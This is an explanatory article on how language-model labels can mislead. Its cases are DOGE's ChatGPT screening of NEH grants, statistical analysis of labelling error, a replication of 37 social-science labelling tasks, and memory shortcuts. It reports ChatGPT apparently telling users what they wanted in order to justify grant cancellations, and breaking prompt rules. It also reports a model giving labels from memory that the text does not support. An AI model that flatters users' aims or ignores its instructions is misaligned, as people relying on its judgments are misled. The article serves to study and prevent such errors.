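The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that has funded scholars, museums and libraries since 1965. Outside experts, staff and an advisory council normally assess each application before the agency's chair decides. In January 2025, executive orders required agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) grants but did not define DEI. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021, when Joe Biden became president, and rated each one high, medium, low or "N/A" (not applicable) for promoting DEI or related causes.

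On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders and soon took over the review. Judge McMahon (2026) noted in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that neither had any experience of government or of awarding grants before joining the administration. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked N/A. He copied short project descriptions from a spreadsheet and gave each to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with "Yes." or "No.", followed by an explanation.

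Fox testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. As with the VA contracts, the model judged projects from a small part of the available text.

Many of the labels are hard to defend. ChatGPT answered Yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition around a whale skeleton, for an edition of ancient Roman laws, and for a project to preserve old radio recordings of the Boston Pops. The High Point Museum in North Carolina had a $349,000 grant to replace its heating and cooling system. *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports ChatGPT's explanation that better conditions for the collections would serve the goal of "greater access to diverse audiences". DOGE cancelled the grant after work had begun, and the museum recovered about 70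 percent of the money.

### What the figure of 1,057 counts

The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief from one of the organisations that sued, explains that Fox produced the list of 1,057 grants by merging ChatGPT's Yes answers with the grants that NEH staff had rated as a risk. Rogelberg instead wrote that ChatGPT had flagged 1,057 of the 1,163 grants it analysed, which would be 91 percent. The 1,163 is probably a row number, since Fox's prompts fill rows 2 to 1163 of the spreadsheet, which makes 1,162 descriptions.

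| Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox gave to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants on the merged "DEI" list, from ChatGPT's labels and the staff ratings together |
| Roughly 400 | Biden-era grants that neither ChatGPT nor the staff had flagged |
| 1,477 | Grants that DOGE terminated |
| About 40 | Biden-era grants that DOGE kept |

The misreading is easy to make because, although McMahon's opinion describes the merging of the lists, a later passage gives the figure of 1,057 right after a discussion of ChatGPT's labels.

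If the roughly 400 unflagged grants were all among the 1,162, ChatGPT answered Yes at most about 760 times, which puts its own flag rate at no more than about 66 percent, rather than 91 percent. Counting the Yes answers in Fox's spreadsheet would give the actual rate. The spreadsheet is Exhibit 11 in the list of court documents that the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) has published.

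A flag rate of 91 percent would have been a warning even before anyone read a label. One reason is that a label which applies to almost everything hardly helps to tell the grants apart. Another is arithmetical. The share of flags that are correct can't exceed the share of grants that really belong in the category, divided by the share flagged:

correct share of flags ≤ true share of grants / flagged share of grants

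Suppose a quarter of the grants concerned DEI. If ChatGPT flagged 91 percent of them, at most 25/91, or 27 percent, of its flags could be right, even if it found every true case. If it flagged 66 percent, at most 38 percent could be right. Most of the flags could be right only if the true share were much higher than a quarter.

That is possible if "relate at all" is taken literally. Congress told the NEH to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", so a large share of its grants will have some connection to diversity. On that reading, the label mostly shows that a project belongs to the humanities.

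According to the brief, Fox used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had marked N/A. If so, each Yes from ChatGPT contradicted somebody who knew the agency's work, which was another reason to doubt the results. The staff ratings amounted to a hand-coded sample, so Fox could have read 50 of the disagreements to see which answer was right.

Better labels would still have saved few grants, since DOGE later cancelled most of the roughly 400 that nobody had flagged. It did so because they dated from the Biden years and did not seem to match the new administration's priorities. In all, it cancelled about 97 percent of the grants.

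### How Fox could have tested the labels

The Yes answers mix labeling errors with disagreements about what counts as DEI, and a written definition would have separated the two. Asked under oath how he decided what counted as a minority, Fox answered, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". By that standard, a documentary about the 1873 Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana, concerns DEI. Fox said that it did, but Michael McDonald, then the NEH's acting chairman, said that it didn't. Checking the model could not resolve that disagreement, because it was about what counts as DEI. The labels for the heating system and the whale skeleton were wrong even by Fox's definition.

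A usable codebook might count a grant as DEI only if its main purpose is to change who takes part in an institution or how the institution treats them. It could exclude projects on the history of a particular group, building repairs, and proposals that merely contain words such as "inclusive", since applicants often use phrases they think the funder wants to read. Even with a definition, a model may rely instead on what it associates with the category's name, as Li found with political texts. Fox could have tested for this by giving the category a neutral name, such as "category 7", and checking whether the labels changed.

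Known negatives would have measured how often the model said Yes when it should have said No. These are texts that clearly don't belong in the category, which the researcher mixes into the batch without marking them. Fox could have written 50 descriptions of roof repairs, Latin dictionaries and the like. If ChatGPT had flagged nine of them, its false-positive rate would have been about 18 percent, and 1,000 unrelated grants would yield about 180 wrong flags. If it had flagged none, the true rate would probably be below 6 percent. (When an error doesn't occur in n trials, 3/n is a good approximation to the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval.)

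The batch happened to contain some known negatives. Rogelberg found 11 grants for heating and cooling equipment in the spreadsheet, and ChatGPT had flagged two of them as DEI. The second was for the Shelburne Museum in Vermont, and ChatGPT's reason was that the project addressed environmental sustainability, which isn't DEI. Two out of 11 is also 18 percent, but with so few cases the true error rate for such grants could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The two errors are more awkward because the model labeled the other nine grants correctly, so near-identical projects got opposite labels.

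Planted negatives shouldn't be too easy. Some of the roof repairs should mention "diverse audiences", since real applications do. The batch also needs known positives, because a model that always answers No would pass a test containing only negatives. Pairs of descriptions that differ in a single detail can show whether that detail changes the model's answer. McMahon compared two real grants for discussion programmes involving veterans. ChatGPT answered Yes for the one about Chinese American veterans and No for the one in West Texas. The projects also differed in other ways, so changing only the veterans' ethnicity in one description would be a cleaner test.

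The form of the question may have encouraged errors. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so an explanation that comes after "Yes." can't change the answer and tends to justify it. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them. This is plausible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT answered No many times, so it didn't always agree. Fox could have also asked the opposite question, whether each project was unrelated to DEI, and counted how often ChatGPT answered Yes to both.

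Some of the answers broke the prompt's rules on length and wording. ChatGPT's explanation for the High Point Museum is more than 150 characters long, though the limit was 120. The full prompt also banned the phrase "this description", but the answer about a history of the plastics industry begins "Yes. This description highlights". A short script can count such violations. A model that fails to follow these instructions may also be failing to follow others that are harder to check, though the violations don't show that its labels are wrong.

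Expert override means that someone who knows the subject can reverse a label, and that the reversal counts. The NEH review met the first condition. Fox sent McDonald a spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale", without telling him that ChatGPT had written many of the entries. On 1 April, McDonald recommended sparing the grants whose rationale showed no DEI component. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected this recommendation.

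Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's label. If one label in 20 were wrong, a careful reviewer would find about 35 errors in 700 Yes answers. When a review reverses no labels, probably nobody was checking them. The review would have been a real test if programme officers had labelled 100 random grants using the full applications, without seeing ChatGPT's answers, and Fox had recorded every difference and how it was resolved.

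### The ruling of May 2026

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the scholars and organisations that had sued, and barred the government from giving any effect to the terminations, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants for the viewpoints it saw in them and for their association with the Biden administration. She also held that it had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by using race, sex, religion and similar traits to choose which grants to cancel, and that DOGE had no legal authority to terminate NEH grants. The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reported that it was unclear at the time of the ruling whether the government would appeal.

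McMahon rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so she called ChatGPT its "chosen instrument". She held that once officials act on a model's classifications, these are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the government's argument to lawyers blaming a chatbot for invented cases in their briefs.

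The government said that the court would have to examine each grant to see whether DOGE had classified it properly. McMahon replied, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct." The violation was cancelling grants because they seemed to express a disfavoured view. A written definition and a perfect score on known negatives would not have made the terminations lawful, because a more accurate classifier would only have singled out the disfavoured views more reliably.

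The opinion is still useful evidence about the method. Testimony established that Fox gave no definition, that he and Cavanaugh did not read the applications, and that Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the lists he used to select grants. The strange labels McMahon quotes show that errors occurred, but she chose them to illustrate her point, so they can't show how common errors were. To estimate that, someone would have to label a random sample from the spreadsheet using a written definition.

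McMahon's ruling also sets no standard for how thoroughly an agency must test a model's labels before acting on them. The plaintiffs had originally argued that the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. To decide that claim, the court would have asked whether the agency had examined the relevant data and explained its decision satisfactorily. Recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and McMahon did not need to rule on the claim because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds.

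The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government handed over about 3,700 more, which revealed the use of ChatGPT.

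## Thirty-seven labelling tasks repeated with 18 models

In the NEH review, a museum could lose its grant because of a single wrong label. A researcher comparing two groups of texts seldom needs every label to be right. But errors that are more common in one group (differential error) can ruin the comparison even when most labels are right.

### How wrong labels produce a false difference

Suppose the newspaper example now has 1,000 articles from each side. In each group, 20 percent of the articles are actually hostile to AI, and the model catches 90 percent of these. But party B's papers tend to report politicians' attacks on AI without endorsing them, and the model often mistakes such reports for hostility. It wrongly flags 10 percent of party B's non-hostile articles, compared with 5 percent of party A's.

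| | Party A's papers | Party B's papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truly hostile articles | 200 | 200 |
| Hostile articles the model catches | 180 | 180 |
| Other articles it wrongly flags | 40 | 80 |
| All articles labelled hostile | 220 (22%) | 260 (26%) |

The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance:

z = (0.26 − 0.22) / √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 2.1

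Here 0.24 is the overall rate. By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, so the researcher reports that party B's press is more hostile to AI. That is a Type I error, although 1,840 of the 2,000 labels (92 percent) are right. About 55 percent of samples like this one would give a significant difference, compared with only 5 percent if the labels were correct.

Collecting more articles makes the problem worse, because a larger sample reduces the noise but not the bias. With 10,000 articles per group, the rates are still 22 and 26 percent, but the standard error shrinks and z rises to about 6.6. With 1,000 articles per group, the model's false-positive rates must differ by about 4.7 percentage points to produce a typical z of 1.96. With 100,000 per group, a difference of half a point is enough, and few researchers would notice a gap that small.

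Equal error rates do less harm. If the model wrongly flagged 7.5 percent of the non-hostile articles in both groups, both would come out at 24 percent, with no false difference. But a real difference would shrink. For example, true rates of 20 and 30 percent would be measured as about 24 and 32 percent.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a comparison is reliable. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to estimate how much a new drug raised the risk of a side effect. The true effect was 1.0 on their scale. A labeller that was right 85 percent of the time, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. One that was right almost 94 percent of the time but missed more side effects among treated patients gave 0.37, which makes the drug look much safer than it is. A third, equally accurate but with its misses concentrated among untreated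 patients, gave 1.43.

For scales with several levels, *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors that land in a neighbouring category from those that land further away. Mistaking "mildly hostile" for "very hostile" usually does less damage than mistaking "friendly" for "very hostile", but a simple accuracy score counts them equally.

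### The design of the replication

Baumann and colleagues measured how often errors in real model labels change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. The tasks included deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto was economically left-wing or right-wing, whether a text was humorous, and whether a post contained hate speech. Eighteen models labelled about 145,000 texts, using five to seven prompts for each task, and produced 13 million labels. Many of the 199 prompts came from earlier research. OpenAI's o3 model wrote 72 of them as paraphrases, which the researchers checked by hand.

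To measure errors, they used the objective answer as the truth where one existed. Otherwise they used labels from experts, trained assistants or crowdworkers, dropped the texts on which these people disagreed, and treated the remaining labels as free of error. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between labellers, averaged 0.91 where they could calculate it.

That assumption is generous, because alpha was only 0.26 and 0.38 for two politeness tasks, and many tasks had just one human label per text, so nobody could check agreement. Some apparent model errors may be human errors. However, dropping the disputed texts probably made the remaining ones easier to label than a typical corpus.

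Next, they formed 2,361 hypotheses by splitting each collection of texts in two. One hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and another that tweets containing "Trump" more often describe content moderation as a problem. Nearly half the splits used information from the original data, such as the author's gender. The rest used keywords, text length or a random division. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with the human labels and with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, which they call a configuration.

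LLM hacking occurs when a configuration leads to the wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. A Type I error occurs when the model's labels show a significant difference between the groups but the human labels don't. A Type II error is the reverse. When both sets of labels show a significant difference, the model's result can still have the wrong sign (Type S) or the wrong size (Type M).

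The LLM hacking risk combines three of these and leaves out Type M:

risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2

The Type I rate is the share of wrong results among hypotheses for which the human labels show no difference. The other two rates are shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels do show a difference. Dividing the sum of the three rates by two gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight, however many there are of each. For GPT-4o, the risk is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31 percent. In a field where most of the differences that researchers look for don't exist, the share of wrong conclusions would be closer to 26 percent.

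Feasibility is the share of hypotheses for which at least one configuration gives a particular wrong answer. It measures how often a researcher could get that answer by trying every configuration and reporting the one that gives the result they want, whereas the risk assumes the researcher picks one reasonable configuration and sticks with it.

### How often the conclusions were wrong

The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of hypotheses, and the smallest models for about half. The table shows selected results and gives the size of each Llama model in billions of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

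| Source of labels | Risk | Type I | Type II | Type S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Larger models missed fewer real differences than the smallest, but produced about as many false differences. Random labels produced far fewer false differences, because random errors affect both groups equally. This strongly suggests that the models' errors were related to the groups being compared, as in the newspaper example. In several tasks, the models also did worse than labels with randomly generated errors and the same accuracy.

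When a model found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41 to 77 percent on average, depending on the model. Only 2.7 percent of GPT-4o's estimates were within 10 percent of the estimate from human labels.

The risk varied widely by task, from as low as 5 percent for detecting humour to above 65 percent for some models on tasks such as judging ideology or factual accuracy. High accuracy reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Baumann and colleagues measured accuracy with the weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still carried a risk of 50 percent. Agreement between human coders did not predict where the models would fail, so a codebook that people apply consistently may still be unsafe to use with a model.

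Part of the 31 percent comes from the way the study counts errors. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's give 0.051, that counts as a Type II error, although the two results are almost identical. Type I errors were much more common, reaching almost 70 percent, where the p-value from human labels was close to 0.05. Baumann and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimates themselves differed. The human and model estimates were statistically distinguishable in 58 to 66 percent of the cases counted as LLM hacking. The rest may include some real errors that the test was too weak to confirm, but many are probably near misses around the threshold. Wrong conclusions also occurred far from the threshold, so a result from model labels can be wrong even when its p-value is very small.

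Adding examples or writing longer instructions won't remove the risk of error, but changing a prompt's wording may still change the conclusion. In a statistical analysis of what predicted the errors, the type of prompt (with or without worked examples) and its level of detail together accounted for about 0.1 percent of the variance the analysis could explain, which was only 15 percent of the total. However, two prompts of the same type and level of detail can give different labels. The best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than ten points of F1 on average, and the analysis counted accuracy separately from prompt type and detail.

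### Getting any answer by trying enough prompts

At least one configuration found a statistically significant difference for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no true difference. By choosing among configurations, a researcher could also hide 98.1 percent of the true differences and reverse 68.3 percent of them. With only the seven best models to choose from, a false positive was still possible for 69.7 percent of the hypotheses with no true difference.

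These figures follow fairly directly from the 31 percent risk, although they sound more alarming. Eighteen models with five prompts each give 90 configurations. If each had an independent 26 percent chance of a false positive, ten attempts would produce at least one about 95 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.95. Even a perfectly valid test would produce at least one false positive 99 percent of the time over 90 independent attempts.

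Each attempt is also cheap. Running all the replication's texts and prompts through GPT-4o and its smaller version cost about $520. A reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell how many others the researcher tried, and rerunning that prompt will probably reproduce the result.

### Newer models

The 18 models were Llama 3 models from Meta, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 from Alibaba, Gemma 3 from Google, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024. Much more capable models have appeared since, but nobody seems to have repeated the 37 tasks with them.

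The closest later test is by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They tried 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, from GPT 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, with 11 combinations of prompts and settings. They used only two tasks, both with known answers. One was to identify which of 100 scientific peer reviews an AI had written. The reviews dated from 2020, before public chatbots, so the right answer was presumably none. The other was to compare 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and say which day in each pair had fewer calories. It was the second day in about half of the pairs.

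The five newest models, released from mid-April 2026 onwards, did well on the reviews, each attributing no more than about 2 percent of them to AI under any combination. Somewhat older models could still make errors because of a detail such as batch size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the 100 reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 11 to 13 when it received them in batches of ten.

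On the diaries, with 100 pairs, a model had to choose the second day 59 percent of the time for the result to be significant. Only two of the 184 usable combinations reached that level. But 44 reached 53 percent, and that rate would give a z of about 5.7 across the full dataset of 9,161 pairs.

Newer models probably make fewer errors on many of the 37 tasks too. Among the models Baumann and colleagues tested, those with higher scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning had lower risk. False positives are less certain to become rarer, since they were barely rarer with the best model than with the smallest. A more accurate model also encourages researchers to label larger collections, in which smaller differences in error rates become statistically significant.

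### Correcting the labels with a hand-coded sample

A researcher can remove the bias without finding a better model. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning. The model labels every text, people hand-code a random sample, and the errors they find there correct the whole set. In its simplest form:

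corrected label = model label + (R/π) × (human label − model label)

R is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text would be chosen for hand-coding. If nobody coded the text, the model's label stays the same. It also stays the same if a person coded the text and agreed with the model, because the difference in the last bracket is 0. If the person disagreed, the label changes by 1/π, because each hand-coded text represents 1/π texts in the collection.

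Suppose the newspaper researcher hand-codes 100 randomly chosen articles from each side, so that π = 100/1,000 = 0.1. A typical sample of party A's articles contains four that the model wrongly flagged and two hostile ones that it missed. Each wrongly flagged article gets a corrected label of 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9, and each missed one gets 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10. These numbers make no sense as labels for single articles, but their total is right:

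- Party A: 220 − (4 × 10) + (2 × 10) = 200 hostile articles, or 20 percent.
- Party B: 260 − (8 × 10) + (2 × 10) = 200 hostile articles, or 20 percent.

The false difference is gone, and the researcher didn't have to know that the model is less accurate on text that quotes politicians, or even suspect that its errors differed between the groups.

The correction works only if the researcher knows π for every text and π is always above zero. Picking articles that look interesting, or stopping when the coder gets bored, breaks the first condition, and leaving out all the long articles breaks the second. Researchers may oversample difficult texts, provided they record each text's probability of selection. The correction moves the results towards what the human coders would have said, so it can't repair a codebook that defines hostility badly.

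Egami and colleagues replace the raw model label in the formula with a prediction of the human label. The prediction comes from a second, statistical model, which they train on the hand-coded texts using the language model's label and other information about each text. They split the texts into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that the second model can't just reproduce labels it was trained on. If a language model is often wrong, the second model can give its label little weight. With the raw label, a language model that was right only 80 percent of the time could make the newspaper estimate noisier than one based on the hand-coded articles alone.

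### What the correction costs

The number of errors in a real sample of 100 articles will vary around the typical number. The sample might include five wrongly flagged articles from party B, or twelve, and the formula multiplies each error by ten. The standard error of the corrected difference is therefore about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the uncorrected difference. The researcher avoids a false finding, but the larger standard error makes it easier to miss a real difference between the parties.

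The next table compares the options. The middle column shows the results if both groups are equally hostile, and the last column shows them if party B's true rate is 26 percent instead of 20. The model's error rates stay the same throughout.

| Labels used | Chance of finding a false difference | Chance of finding a true 6-point difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels for all 2,000 articles | 5% | 89% |
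| Uncorrected model labels | 55% | 99% |
| Model labels corrected with 200 human ones | 5% | 30% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 5% | 17% |

The 99 percent for uncorrected labels is so high because the model's errors happen to exaggerate the true difference. If party A's papers were six points more hostile, the same error rates would almost hide the difference, and the researcher would find it only about 8 percent of the time.

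Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real data when they tested 21 ways of using human labels. Using uncorrected model labels, or replacing some of them with human labels, produced false positives for 30 to 38 percent of true nulls. Egami's method reduced this rate substantially. A related method, confidence-driven inference, which learns how much to rely on the model's labels, brought the rate down to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections raised the share of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction.

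The most surprising result was that human labels often did better alone. A random sample of 100 human-labelled texts controlled false positives better than uncorrected model labels for an entire collection of up to 10,000 texts. Labelling 100,000 texts with the same model would not have helped, because a larger sample doesn't remove bias. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20 percent, lower on average than with any method that used a model. Part of that risk comes from the smaller sample, since the benchmark used human labels for all the texts.

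### Whether to correct or to drop the model

Egami and colleagues give a different reason for correction, which is to get estimates without systematic bias and confidence intervals that contain the true value as often as they should. In a simulation with labels that were 90 percent accurate, uncorrected 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. Across 18 datasets, their method had low bias, and its intervals contained the true value as often as they should. Its typical error was similar to that of methods without such guarantees.

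Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, reach a similar view from economics. In their applications to finance and political economy, changing the model or the prompt altered the size, sign and statistical significance of the results. They argue that a researcher who uses model labels to estimate a relationship has to collect a hand-coded sample, which they call a validation sample. They describe model labels as "amplifiers" of this sample and find that using both often gives more precise estimates than using the sample alone.

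The newspaper example is consistent with these findings, since correction raised the chance of finding the true difference from 17 to 30 percent. Even if the model labelled an unlimited number of articles, though, the 100 hand-coded ones from each side would be worth only about 205, because the model makes too many errors. Its labels would add much more if it were right 99 percent of the time.

This probably explains much of the disagreement. Correction is worthwhile when the model is accurate and the collection is far larger than the hand-coded sample. Many of the 37 tasks were difficult for the models, and some of the collections had only a few hundred texts. Baumann and colleagues let human labels cover up to 70 percent of a collection, which leaves little for a model's labels to add. The second model in Egami's method also needs enough hand-coded texts to learn from, and the software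 sometimes failed with the smallest samples until Baumann and colleagues changed its settings.

They advise using the uncorrected mixture when missing a real effect would be the worse mistake. That seems risky, because its false-positive rate is at least 30 percent and the errors may hide the effect the researcher is looking for. A better approach is to hand-code a random sample first, then calculate the result with and without the corrected model labels. Both results are valid if the sample is large enough, and the one with the smaller standard error is more useful. The researcher should commit to this rule in advance to avoid picking the more exciting answer. At five minutes an article, coding 200 articles takes about 17 hours.

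For prediction tasks, such as forecasting share prices from the news, Ludwig and colleagues separately require that the test texts not be in the model's training data. Otherwise, the model may be recalling the outcome. They found signs that models had seen some economic datasets. Models may also have seen the 21 public datasets in the replication. If some models had seen the human labels during training, their error rates on new texts would be higher than those Baumann and colleagues measured.

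### Reporting results across many prompts and models

A researcher with no hand-coded sample can at least show how much the results depend on the configuration. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting the results from every model and prompt tested, including effect sizes and p-values. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for setting in advance how many prompts, models and repeated runs to use and how to combine the answers. In the paper's demonstrations, changes such as rewording a prompt or switching models shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

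Such a report can expose a fragile finding. Yang and Wang repeated a study of Russian state television. The original study, which used human labels, found that the news was more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news than with bad, by about 0.24 in probability. Yang and Wang tried eight models and got a similar gap with some of them, but the reverse with two. A researcher who used only one of the eight could have reported either conclusion in good faith, depending on the model.

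Agreement between models is less informative. Yang and Wang also rescored pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme in 30 American schools. Scores from all eight models indicated that the programme helped, with estimated effects from 0.19 to 0.35, but human scores gave an estimate of 0.44. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones gave a rather small effect, so choosing that model wouldn't have solved the problem. The models may have shared a tendency to underrate the treated pupils' essays, and adding a ninth model might not have revealed it. A random sample of human scores could have corrected for it.

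Thomas and colleagues also consider reporting many results an inadequate safeguard against p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one is significant. A researcher determined to mislead can run 50 prompts and report only the ten that agree. Ordinary pre-registration doesn't help much either, because the model and the texts already exist, so the researcher can try everything out before registering the plan.

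Their remedy is to register the study for a model that has not yet been released. The researcher settles the prompts and the analysis on current models, publishes rules for which future models qualify, and runs the final analysis on the first qualifying model released. In their data, the wait would have averaged about two weeks. When a combination of model and settings had produced a false effect, the next model failed to reproduce it in 17 of 23 cases for the peer reviews and 32 of 44 for the food diaries. They also registered their own experiment, in which six of seven false effects disappeared with the next model.

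Some of these effects would have disappeared anyway, because Thomas and colleagues counted any food-diary result of 53 percent or more as a false effect, and with 100 pairs a result can easily reach 53 percent by luck. The procedure is still a sensible defence against picking prompts, but it does nothing about a bias that successive models share. If the next model also mistakes a quoted attack on AI for an editorial, party B's papers will again look more hostile than they are.

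## Labels that are true but not supported by the text

A hand-coded sample can correct a model's labels only if the coders judge the text itself. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often newspapers mention people's occupations, and one article reports only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks. A model might label her occupation "entertainer", which is true of the American singer, but the article mentions no occupation, so the correct label is "cannot determine".

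Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, call it a memory shortcut when a model fills a gap in the text with something it learned in training. They say a label has evidential validity if the text supports it, whether or not the label is true. Evidential validity is part of construct validity because the study defines its variable as something the text contains.

| Label for occupation | True of the singer | Not true of the singer |
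| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported by the text (valid) | "Sheryl Crow, the singer, likes long walks": entertainer | "Sheryl Crow, a plumber, likes long walks": plumber |
| Not supported by the text (invalid) | "Sheryl Crow likes long walks": entertainer | "Sheryl Crow likes long walks": politician |

A fact-checker would catch the error at the bottom right but not the one at the bottom left.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that leading models answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly even when the documents supplied with them didn't contain enough information. True but unsupported answers are fine for someone who just wants the answer, but they mislead a researcher who is measuring what newspapers tell their readers, because the articles will look more informative than they are.

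### Famous names in invented texts

Wang and Song chose 995 people with the most-viewed pages on English Wikipedia and took their occupation, age, country and gender from Wikidata, a public database. They gave each person up to four control names. One shared the first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by one edit, and one was an unrelated invented name fitting the same region and gender.

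Wang and Song then wrote short texts and used each one with both the famous name and its controls. Some texts contradicted the facts, either directly, for example by calling the person a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, or through hints such as a birth year and a job installing boilers. Others omitted the facts and mentioned only something like joining a choir. Wang and Song knew the right labels without needing coders because they had written the texts themselves. Only the name changed, so any systematic difference between the labels had to come from the name.

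Wang and Song tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in late October 2026, with 121,594 different prompts per model. In the basic prompt, they told the model to "use only information that the text states or clearly implies" and to choose "cannot determine" otherwise. They looked for patterns in the results for 300 of the famous people, settled on ten comparisons for each model, and then ran those once on the other 695.

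### Contradiction and silence

The models recognised between 93 and 99 percent of the famous people, but under the basic prompt, none ever chose the remembered label when the text contradicted the facts. Older systems did worse. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that in 2021, Longpre and colleagues found models relying on memory when the names in a text had been swapped. By 2024, Xie and colleagues had found that leading models readily accepted text that contradicted their memory if it was coherent.

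The Winnipeg text is a fairly easy test, though. A plumber called Sheryl Crow is obviously somebody else, so the model can follow the text without contradicting anything it learned about the singer. An article that got the singer's age wrong would be a harder test, and Wang and Song didn't try one.

When the text didn't state a person's occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna assigned the remembered occupation 17.0% of the time when the name was famous and never when it was invented. The gap between famous and invented names was 14.9 percentage points for age and 6.8 for country. In the held-out group of 695, the gap for occupation was 16.3 points, so the result wasn't limited to the first 300.

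Luna gave famous people 359 unsupported labels across these three categories, and 354 of them (98.6 percent) were true of the person. For occupation alone, 163 of 167 were true.

Names that shared only a first name or surname with a famous person produced no shortcuts, which is good evidence that Luna was responding to the person rather than the sound of the name. Wang and Song also point out that there were no occupation shortcuts for the 14 famous people Luna didn't recognise. That adds little, because even if shortcuts occurred at a rate of 17 percent, a group of 14 people would have none about 7 percent of the time by chance.

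Luna's label is arguably defensible because the name itself implies the occupation. Most people who read that Sheryl Crow likes long walks will think of the singer, and the prompt allowed labels that the text "clearly implies". Wang and Song's rule doesn't allow a name to count as evidence. A codebook for human coders could reasonably allow it or not, but should specify which.

### False differences made of true labels

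Memory shortcuts cause differential error because they affect only people the model knows, and some of those more than others. Luna's rate of memory shortcuts for occupation was 26.5 percent for musicians and 13.9 percent for film and television figures. If a researcher had 200 articles about each group and none mentioned an occupation, labels produced at these rates would suggest that newspapers mention musicians' occupations almost twice as often. The difference would be a statistically significant Type I error (z of about 3.1), even though nearly all the labels would be true of the people in the articles.

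Names can also affect scores. In another part of the experiment, the models read notes about job applicants and rated their suitability for leadership from 1 to 10. When a note mentioned only hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from 1.08. Luna's rose by 0.22, from 4.70, but that increase wasn't significant in the held-out group after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude gave almost every applicant a 5.

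Gemini's result matters for studies that score politicians by name, as zroe1's did. Gemini never filled in a missing occupation, but the name still affected its ratings. The rating scale had no "cannot determine" option, so the model had to give a number even when the text was a note about baking bread.

### Threats and rewards in the prompt

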